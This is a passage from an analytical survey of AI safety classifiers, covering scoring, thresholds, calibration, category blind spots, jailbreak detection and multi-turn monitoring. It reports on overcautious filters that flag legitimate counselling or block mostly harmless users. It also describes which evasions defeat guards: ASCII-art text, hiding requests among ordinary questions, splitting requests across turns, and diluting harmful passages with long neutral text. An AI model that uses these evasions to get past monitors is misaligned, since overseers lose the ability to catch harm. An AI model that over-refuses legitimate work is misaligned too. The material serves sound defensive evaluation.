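On easier public tests, where each text gets one verdict, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 test set and 79.3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 83.7 and 83.5 for a model less than a hundredth of the size. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different policies and HaloGuard's training data included ToxicChat's training set. But they are consistent with OpenAI's own assessment that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The case for gpt-oss-safeguard is strongest when the policy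 is new or changes often.

The reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI handles this by using small classifiers to pick out relevant content first, and sometimes by letting the reasoning model finish its check after the user has seen the content. The written reasoning can help a reviewer understand a decision, but OpenAI warns that it may include rules that are not in the policy, so a reviewer should check any rule it cites.

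NVIDIA uses less computation, with a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, trained it partly on examples of following a supplied policy in fields such as healthcare and finance. A larger model wrote the sample reasoning, and another model shortened it. With reasoning off, the model takes about 33 milliseconds on average to check a text against a custom policy.

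Reasoning didn't reliably make the classifier more accurate. Average F1 on custom policies was 0.85 with or without it. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.89 on a set of tax policies but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.86 on general safety policies. Individual scenarios varied even more, with F1 rising from 0.72 to 0.83 in one about games and falling from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film. An operator would have to test both modes on its own policy. Singh and colleagues recommend the direct mode for live filtering and reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

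### From a verdict word to a score

Markov and colleagues' classifier outputs a number for each category. A guard model built from an ordinary language model writes a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which can't be compared with a threshold. However, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. Llama Guard gives its verdict at the start of its output, so the probability of "unsafe" at that point can serve as a score.

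There are several ways to calculate the score. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard model to a local language setting, starts from the word the model wrote. If the word is "unsafe", its probability is the score. If it is "safe", as here, the score is one minus its probability, or 0.40. A more common method compares only the two verdict words, which gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. With a threshold of 0.35, only the first method would flag this text.

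Capitalisation can also affect the score. IBM's guard model answers "Yes" if it finds a risk and "No" if it doesn't, but "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.45, a score that counts only the capitalised words is 0.47. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the variants of each answer among the most likely tokens, which raises the score to 0.55 and changes the verdict from harmless to risky.

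HaloGuard extends this method from two words to 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a type of content. It uses the probability of the label it generates as the score for that category.

These methods work only if the operator can see the token probabilities. Some commercial services hide them, especially for reasoning models. In that case, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence, and the guide to gpt-oss-safeguard includes an output format with a field for this. A stated confidence such as "high" is much coarser than a probability, so the operator has fewer thresholds to choose from.

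### Choosing a threshold

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses two thresholds to turn a Bangla classifier's scores into actions. The system refuses a prompt if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.43. If the probability is lower, the system calculates the classifier's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class. If the uncertainty is at least 0.45, the prompt goes to review. Otherwise it passes.

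Suppose the classes are unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive. A prompt with probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 has an uncertainty of 0.65 and goes to review. One with probabilities of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02 passes because its probability of being safe is fairly high. The developers also keep a stricter setting with a refusal threshold of 0.35, which would refuse the second prompt. They chose the standard thresholds on a development set of only 348 prompts, so a different sample might have produced somewhat different values.

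One threshold rarely suits every category. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each label, so an operator can accept more false alarms for nerve agents than for legal advice. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, also sets different thresholds for prompts and replies, and for inputs with and without an image.

To set the thresholds for the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic first decided how many false positives it would tolerate. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. The limit was 5% for single-turn WildChat conversations, and the classifiers could add up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Anthropic then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within these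 limits. The looser limits for single-turn prompts and OR-Bench matter to chemistry students because their questions are more likely than most to resemble violations.

Thresholds may also stop working when a company updates its classifier. If the new version generally gives higher scores, the old threshold will flag more text even though the policy hasn't changed. When OpenAI launched omni-moderation, it said the model's scores would be much more consistent across future versions because they were now calibrated.

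### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of violations. For example, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should violate the policy. Many classifiers rank texts well from least to most harmful but produce scores that can't be read as probabilities.

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort a classifier's decisions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A classifier that was always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20.

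*Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026) measured the calibration of six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors, so a low calibration error doesn't mean that a classifier catches most harmful content.

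Temperature scaling is an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It converts the probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of harmful and harmless. It then divides the log-odds by a fixed number, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of about 4. Dividing by a temperature of 4 gives log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73. The best temperatures for the models in *Safety-Flag* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

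The scaling doesn't change the order of the texts' scores, and with a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't change any decisions. But with a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would have flagged the text in this example before the scaling and would let it through afterwards. An operator who recalibrates a classifier therefore has to reset any threshold other than 0.5.

Temperature scaling also can't help decide which texts to send to a person, since that depends on how the texts rank by confidence, and scaling doesn't change the ranking. Yibo Hu measured the error rate on the items left unreviewed if people check the half about which the model is least confident. For Gemma-2-9B it was 8.4%, down from 17.3% for all items. For OLMo it was still 24.7%, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence, and this kind of review would miss them.

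The four guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models, and they were better calibrated. Two of them, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, still missed 50.2% and 34.5% of the harmful items, partly because their policies did not cover some of the harms.

Good calibration on a test set may not carry over to real traffic. Half the items in *Safety-Flag* were harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.9 there means harmful texts outnumber harmless ones nine to one at that score. If only one text in a thousand is harmful in real traffic, there are 999 harmless texts for each harmful one, rather than one. Assuming both kinds otherwise look the same as in the test, the ratio of harmful to harmless texts at that score becomes 9 to 999, so a text that scores 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

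### When violations are rare

Even a classifier with very good error rates can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a company checks one million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) violate its policy. The classifier detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It flags 950 violating conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%.

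The assumed rate is realistic for a single category, since Markov and colleagues found self-harm in a smaller share of prompts. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
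| Violations in 1% of conversations | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

Perfect detection barely improves precision, while cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten makes nearly half the flags correct. This is one reason HaloGuard's developers put so much effort into harmless examples. Even so, if its smaller model performed on this traffic as it did on benchmarks, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The actual figure would probably be higher, since benchmarks contain more tricky harmless prompts than ordinary traffic does.

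Whether 8.7% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it sends a conversation to a second check, running 10,940 checks to find 950 violations may be reasonable. If it bans the user, the company would wrongly ban thousands of people.

*Safety-Flag* measures this trade-off with a weighted error score, where lower is better. It multiplies the false-positive rate by the share of texts that are harmless, multiplies the miss rate by the share that are harmful and by how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, and adds the two results. Gemma misses only 7.5% of harmful texts but wrongly flags 27% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of texts were violations, Gemma would score better than OLMo only if a miss were at least about 370 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems too high for shoplifting advice but could be far too low for help with a biological weapon.

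A more careful second classifier, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI use, can remove many false alarms. *PGuard* supports the same arrangement, with a separate reasoning model as the second step. For the light first check, Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chat model's internal signals.

Suppose a second classifier is run on the 10,940 flagged conversations, and it detects 95% of the violations among them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 900 true flags and 500 false ones would remain, which raises precision to 64%. The company would catch about 90% of all violations instead of 95%. The second classifier would probably do somewhat worse in practice, because the harmless conversations it receives are the ones that resembled violations closely enough for the first classifier to flag them.

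## Where category coverage ends

A second classifier can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a violation that the first one let through. A violation can get through because it scores just under the threshold, the policy has no category for it, the classifier learned its category badly, or the category doesn't apply to images. A category can also be too broad for a particular product, so the classifier flags conversations nobody wants to stop.

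### A test across eleven harms

Waibl and colleagues built the BELLS-O test sets around 11 harm categories. They took three from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other eight came from a review of published taxonomies and range from hate speech and self-harm to "integrity and quality", which covers plagiarism, cheating, fake credentials and spam.

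The set for input classifiers has 100 harmful prompts per category and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote roughly 30% of the harmful prompts, took 40% from existing datasets and had an uncensored language model write most of the rest. They left out borderline cases, so any harmful prompt a system misses is a clear violation. A similar set of 1,300 prompts with replies tests output moderation. It excludes hate speech because most hate speech prompts are statements, and a reply that merely agrees adds little new harm.

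The synthetic prompts distorted the first results. A small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and outperformed the other systems by a wide margin, but a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and its phrasing may have made them easier for the small model to detect. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates barely changed.

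The table shows some of the final results, mostly averaged over five runs.

| System | Prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Replies detected | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
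| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial texts as harmful. If the operator lets them through, detection of harmful prompts drops from 94.9% to 82.3%, so this setting matters more than the choice between several of the leading systems.

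The low false-positive rates were measured using everyday requests on varied subjects, chosen to be unambiguous. They don't show how often a system would flag an ambiguous but harmless request, such as a shop owner asking how thieves work.

### Absent categories and weak ones

Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot if a system's detection rate there is at least 20 percentage points below its own overall rate. Of the 30 blind spots they found, 12 concern integrity and quality, and 7 concern manipulation. The table gives examples.

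| System | Blind spot | Text checked | Detection in category | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text analysis service | Cyberattacks | Prompts | 7.0% | 52.9% |
| Microsoft's text analysis service | Privacy | Prompts | 13.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Integrity and quality | Replies | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Manipulation | Prompts | 38.0% | 74.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hate speech | Prompts | 42.2% | 70.4% |
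| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Self-harm | Prompts | 38.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Self-harm | Prompts | 66.6% | 89.5% |

Microsoft's moderation service is the clearest case of missing categories. It scores text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It detected at least 90% of the prompts about hate, sexual content and self-harm, but only 29% of those about illegal activities and hardly any about hacking. These figures come from a single run, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

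OpenAI's low rate for manipulation, 38%, probably reflects both failures to apply the policy and harms that the policy leaves out. BELLS-O's manipulation category includes scams, fraud and phishing as well as psychological manipulation and misinformation. OpenAI's illicit category covers advice on fraud, so omni-moderation should catch those prompts. But OpenAI has no obvious category for requests to help make a partner feel worthless, which is cruel but often legal. For illegal activities, which match the illicit category much more closely, omni-moderation detected 84% of prompts and 76% of replies.

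Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the hateful prompts, even though it has a category for hate. Omni-moderation caught 76% of the same prompts, so most of them were detectable.

ShieldGemma is not on the list of blind spots because its overall rate is 18.3%, so no category can be 20 points below it. It caught none of the prompts about privacy or cyberattacks, which is consistent with the *Safety-Flag* finding that it misses most harms outside its four types. It also caught only 3% of the hate speech and 4% of the sexual content, although Google's policy covers both, so an operator can't learn a classifier's coverage from its list of categories alone.

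General chat models also have blind spots, even though this test gave them no list of categories, only a short instruction to say whether the text was harmful. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly on prompts about self-harm but detected 95% and 89% of harmful replies on the same subject. One possible reason is that a suicidal person's question can be read as a need for help, whereas a reply that names a lethal dose is plainly harmful.

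With about 100 prompts per category, each category's rate has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so some of the smaller blind spots may be due to chance.

### Rules for particular industries

Banks and schools have rules that general-purpose categories leave out. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers on such rules, using more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents and sorted them into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with harmless texts on the same topics.

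The researchers ran 19 classifiers on the resulting texts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of them. GDPR is the EU's data protection law.

| Classifier | Messaging platforms | GDPR | Finance | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
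| OpenAI omni-moderation | 22.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 59.1 |
| Microsoft's text analysis service | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The scores for code generation show that a general policy can have little to do with an industry's rules. Many of the violations are insecure programming patterns, but OpenAI's classifier is built to detect content such as illicit advice and hate, not careless security flaws. Its score of 0.3 is poor for a software company that expected it to flag those flaws, but OpenAI never offered it for that purpose.

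About half of the texts break a rule, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 67. Llama Guard 4 scored less than that on messaging rules, at 62.1. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 did about as well as random guessing in every field, with F1 scores between 46 and 52. Its recall was also close to 50% throughout, which implies that only about half of its flags were correct.

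An upgrade can also reduce coverage. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, F1 on messaging rules rose from 49.7 to 62.1, but F1 on GDPR rules fell from 64.4 to 6.0. A company that relied on the older model for privacy would need to repeat its tests before switching. Larger models didn't always do better either. In finance, the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 90.4, while the 5-billion-parameter version scored 85.0.

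Language models wrote all the test texts, and the violations in them may be more obvious than those of real employees or customers. Kang and colleagues found that scores varied widely among the risk categories within a field, so a good average for finance doesn't show that a classifier handles both insider trading and money laundering well.

### Images, audio and tools

A classifier may cover a category for only some types of input. Omni-moderation accepts images, but seven of its 13 categories work only on text, including hate, harassment and the two illicit categories. If an image contains writing, an operator could extract the words and submit them as text. The classifier doesn't accept audio, so a voice application has to transcribe speech before checking it.

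Another gap appears when chat models use software tools, such as programs that search the web or send email. According to OpenAI's guide, moderation covers what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, if these appear in the conversation. It doesn't cover the tool's name, description or schema (the specification of its inputs), which the model reads to decide how to use the tool. This poses little risk when developers write the descriptions themselves, but if they connect tools from strangers, the model could read harmful instructions that no classifier has checked.

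Sexual content involving minors is also a text-only category. An image of child abuse can raise omni-moderation's general sexual score but not its score for this category. OpenAI released a separate classifier for such images in November 2026, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*. ROOST, whose free content-review tool Coop supports the classifier, describes the terms of access in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier is free, but organisations must apply to use it and OpenAI must approve them. They must also have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports.

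Platforms already find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, and OpenAI's new classifier looks for images that nobody has catalogued yet. OpenAI published its detection rates by the estimated race of the people shown. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other reported groups. If real images resemble the test set, the classifier would miss nearly four in ten images tagged as Black and at most about one in six in the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since the makers of comparable classifiers publish none and their classifiers may be no better.

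### When a category is too broad

Llama Guard has a category for specialised medical, legal and financial advice. This suits a general chatbot whose operator doesn't want it to give medical advice, but on a counselling service it can flag the conversations the service is meant to provide.

Kim, Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's omni-moderation and ShieldGemma on 258 counselling transcripts in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026). Llama Guard flagged 28%, omni-moderation 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, since counsellors routinely offer suggestions. Without that category, it would have flagged around 3%, much like the others.

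It isn't clear what these percentages are shares of. Kim and colleagues say "annotations", but each classifier gave one verdict per transcript, decided by majority vote over five runs. If an annotation is a transcript, 28% is about 72 of the 258, but that doesn't fit the paper's other results. Llama Guard flagged 34.3% of the items that people had labelled harmful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless items, was 50.9%, so it must have flagged about 32.5% of the harmless items. Its flag rate for harmful and harmless items together must then have been between 32.5% and 34.3%, so the 28% must describe a different set.

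Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless counselling at nearly the same rate regardless of the unit of analysis, so its flags barely help to tell them apart. OpenAI's classifier raised few false alarms but caught only 8.6% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma caught 2.9%. The team's classifier, trained on mental-health conversations, caught 51.4%, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless items.

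The human labels were based on OpenAI's categories, which have no category for specialised advice. Two annotators both labelled only 25 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.64, and then divided the rest between them. A clinician might draw a different line between harmful and acceptable counselling.

### A jailbreak is a way of asking

Someone who wants to know how to shoplift can ask directly, have a fictional character ask, or write the question in code. The request belongs to the illicit category each time. A jailbreak is a way of asking, so it can't be one more category alongside fraud and hate. The same jailbreak can be used for a request from any category, or for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

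A detector can miss a harmful request because it is disguised, or treat the disguise itself as harmful. To test for both errors, BELLS-O rewrites 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests using 13 techniques, producing 6,406 prompts. Some techniques alter the spelling or language, others add a fictional scene or a show of authority, and others hide the request among ordinary questions. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless however it is disguised. They also used three other sets of jailbreak prompts.

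Only Lakera Guard and some of the general chat models were run on both the ordinary moderation test and the jailbreak test. The table compares six of them.

| System | Ordinary prompts detected | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks detected | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 29.3% |
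| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 0.1% | 68.2% | 6.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |

Systems that did well on ordinary moderation did not always do well on jailbreaks. Ministral 3B was statistically tied with the best systems on ordinary prompts, but its jailbreak detection rate was 16 points lower than GPT-5.2's, and it flagged far more harmless prompts. Sonnet detected the fewest ordinary harmful prompts of the six systems but more jailbreaks than either Mistral model. Every system wrongly flagged harmless requests more often when they were disguised.

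Specialised attack detectors can be just as narrow. PIGuard is built to detect prompt injection, which is instructions planted in material a model reads, such as a web page. It caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, but on jailbreaks it caught 72.7% and flagged 58.5% of harmless prompts. It caught fewer than 7% when the harmful request was placed among ordinary questions, probably because such prompts don't look like attacks. The general models had the opposite weakness and caught at most 69.2% of injections, though their instructions asked about harm and didn't mention injections.

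Text drawn with keyboard characters was the hardest disguise to detect. The median detection rate across all systems was 11.6%, and the two detectors that caught most of these prompts also flagged most of the harmless ones.

These results leave out guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which were run only on the ordinary test. Kang and colleagues attacked guard models by adding text optimised to mislead them, and found most of them vulnerable, though less so for severe harms. Each jailbreak in BELLS-O fits into a single message, so a high score there is little evidence of how well a system detects harm spread over several messages.

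### Ways to widen coverage

An operator can supply its own policy at the time of use, so a counselling service could permit advice and a school could prohibit cheating. OpenAI does this internally with a model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Safety reasoning can take a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches.

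Writing down a category also doesn't guarantee that a model will detect it. Waibl and colleagues gave four general models a long moderation prompt, with and without a list of the 11 harm categories. The list raised accuracy by 3.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.8 for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it by 2.8 for Mistral Large 3 and made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 was most accurate with a short prompt that named no categories. Some classifiers can't use a new policy. Kim and colleagues got no reliable results when they gave the classifiers in their study one another's category definitions, and omni-moderation kept using its own labels.

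Narrow classifiers take the opposite approach, covering only a few subjects where a miss could be disastrous. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards of this kind, which hand the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they trigger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests they catch are harmless. If the rate was close to 5%, most of the affected users were probably doing legitimate work, because serious attempts at misuse are much rarer than one session in 20.

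Anthropic has since tightened some safeguards and loosened others. After a jailbreak technique that worked on Fable 5 prompted US export controls, the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That rate applies to one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology remained blocked because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. If the change removed only false positives, at least about 85% of the earlier biology blocks were mistakes, but Anthropic may also have decided to accept slightly more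 risk.

Narrow classifiers can't detect a user's intent any better than broad ones, so in cybersecurity Anthropic also vets users. It gives Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Vetting helps the people Anthropic approves, but an independent researcher without access still gets the weaker model's answer.

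Operators can also combine classifiers. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses one set of classifiers on the written request, another on any uploaded images, and a final check on the finished picture before the user sees it. Each check covers content that the others don't, but false alarms add up. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the system wrongly flags about 3%.

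The choice of which classifiers to combine also matters. Omni-moderation caught 38% of the manipulation prompts in BELLS-O, and Lakera Guard caught 82%. An operator who ran both and blocked anything either one flagged would catch at least 82%, but would also block at least 20.3% of harmless prompts. Replacing omni-moderation with Qwen3Guard would work better, since Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 93% of the manipulation prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's omni-moderation is free, but the operator would have to run Qwen3Guard on its own hardware, at about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts checked one at a time and under a cent in large batches.

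Blocking a message only when two classifiers agree would reduce false alarms, but it would limit coverage to the harms that both detect. If only one has a category for privacy, for example, the pair would let most privacy violations through.

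## What a classifier sees of a conversation

Many classifiers read only one message or exchange at a time, so they can miss a harm that a user spreads over a conversation, even if they cover every harm in the policy. Developers can give the classifier more of the conversation, but longer inputs require more compute and often make detection worse.

### When every turn passes

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. A conversation S consists of turns t₁ to tₙ. A classifier g gives each turn a score between 0 and 1 without reading the others, and flags a turn if the score reaches the threshold τ. Harm has built up over the conversation if three conditions hold:

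- The conversation as a whole violates the policy, or y(S) = 1.
- Every single turn scores below the threshold, or max g(tᵢ) < τ.
- A classifier G that also reads the earlier turns would give at least one turn a score that reaches its own threshold, or max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

Suppose four turns score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier passes all four, even if the conversation as a whole is harmful. A threshold of 0.4 would flag this conversation, but it would also flag every harmless turn that scores at least 0.4. A better classifier might give one of the turns 0.7, so whether a conversation meets the definition depends on the classifier as well as the text.

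A classifier that flagged everything would satisfy the third condition as literally stated, so the condition adds nothing unless G must also let harmless conversations through.

Harm can build up in several ways:

- **Change of aim:** a conversation begins with a legitimate purpose and moves in small steps to a forbidden one.
- **Split request:** the user asks separately for the parts of a forbidden answer and puts them together.
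- **Combined facts:** details that are harmless alone become sensitive together, for instance by identifying a person.
- **References to earlier messages:** a message such as "how long does the second one take?" gets its meaning from earlier text.

Mishra and colleagues also include repeated pressure that wears down a model's refusals, and misleading instructions that a user plants early in the conversation to influence later replies.

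An output classifier has a fair chance of catching a jailbreak in which the user changes aim or refers to earlier messages, because the final reply may be openly harmful. If the user splits the request across messages or collects facts, there may be no harmful reply to flag.

A safe rating for the user's latest message can be weak evidence that the reply will be safe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows conversations with a simulated user to a depth of 101. For much of the conversation beyond a depth of 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated about half or more of the user's messages safe. The share of safe replies was lower and fell further near the end.

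### How much to read, and what it costs

Hu and colleagues calculate how much computation it takes to read a whole conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares every token with every other in each of its layers, which makes 6,144², or about 37.7 million, pairs per layer. The table applies the same calculation to shorter inputs.

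| Input | Tokens | Pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | 256 | 65,536 |
| Last exchange | 512 | 262,144 |
| Window of six messages | 1,536 | 2,359,296 |
| User messages only | 3,072 | 9,437,184 |
| Full transcript | 6,144 | 37,748,736 |

The full transcript is 24 times as long as one message but requires processing 576 times as many token pairs. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so total computation increases by a factor of less than 576. Encoding the 24 messages separately requires only about 1.6 million pairs, which is why some detectors encode each message first and then combine the results.

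These figures are for one check. A classifier that reread the whole conversation after every message would process about 321 million pairs per layer by the end. It can avoid most of this work by storing its earlier calculations. The output guard that Lenin and colleagues built takes about 22 milliseconds per new token, whether it is 128 or 1,024 tokens into a reply, because most of its layers store a fixed-size summary.

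**The last message** takes the least compute to classify and is enough to catch an openly illicit request, but a classifier that sees only this message misses whatever depends on earlier text. This is also a problem in chats between people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the gaming platform, points out that the same message can be harmless or part of grooming, depending on the messages around it.

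**The last exchange** includes the model's reply as well as the user's message, so the classifier can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It can also catch some requests that a user has split into pieces within one long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that these often became detectable once the model started to combine the pieces in its reply. If the pieces came in earlier messages, a classifier that sees only the last exchange may still miss them. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this problem by assessing the reply in the context of the conversation.

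**A sliding window** covers the last few messages and moves forward with the conversation. It catches references to recent messages and requests split between neighbouring ones, but not a link between the first message and the twentieth. Each check takes the same amount of compute however long the conversation gets. The Roblox study uses fixed blocks of 50 lines, partly because language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

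Windows can also leave gaps. For long replies, Lenin and colleagues use one window at the start and one at the end, so that a user can't hide harmful text behind a long harmless opening or ending. Together the windows cover about twice the length the guard was trained on, so the middle of any longer reply goes unchecked.

Giving a classifier the full transcript preserves every link between messages but takes the most compute. Many systems still truncate it. Hu and colleagues keep only the latest 24 messages and the first 256 tokens of each, so their detector can miss the start of a long conversation and the end of a long message.

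A classifier can read the whole transcript but judge only part of it. *TRACE* (2026) uses a baseline in which Llama Guard 3 receives the full conversation but judges whether the last message is safe, given where the conversation is heading. This lets the system replace a single reply instead of ending the conversation.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can work well when the conversation is short. Mishra and colleagues tested two small guard models on conversations with three user messages each, with attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695, although both had scored close to 1 on synthetic conversations. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

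**A compressed history** might contain only the user's messages, a summary, or a selection of passages. If it keeps the relevant text, it can preserve links across a long conversation with much less computation than the full history requires.

### How harmless text hides harmful text

Guard models are trained mostly on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 of them on longer inputs, two in both a strict and a loose setting, by placing harmful and harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text. On average, the detection rate fell by 50 percentage points as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows results for five of the models.

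| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The middle column covers inputs about as long as the 24-message conversation above. At that length, the two Llama Guard models had already lost most of their detection ability, while gpt-oss-safeguard had lost almost none.

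Chen and colleagues then filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead of neutral text. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, whereas with neutral text it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss with neutral text comes from dilution, as the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of the input.

This happens because a transformer-based guard model gives every token a weight, called attention, when it reaches its verdict. The weights add up to one, so more neutral text leaves less weight for the harmful passage. In six models the team examined, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe".

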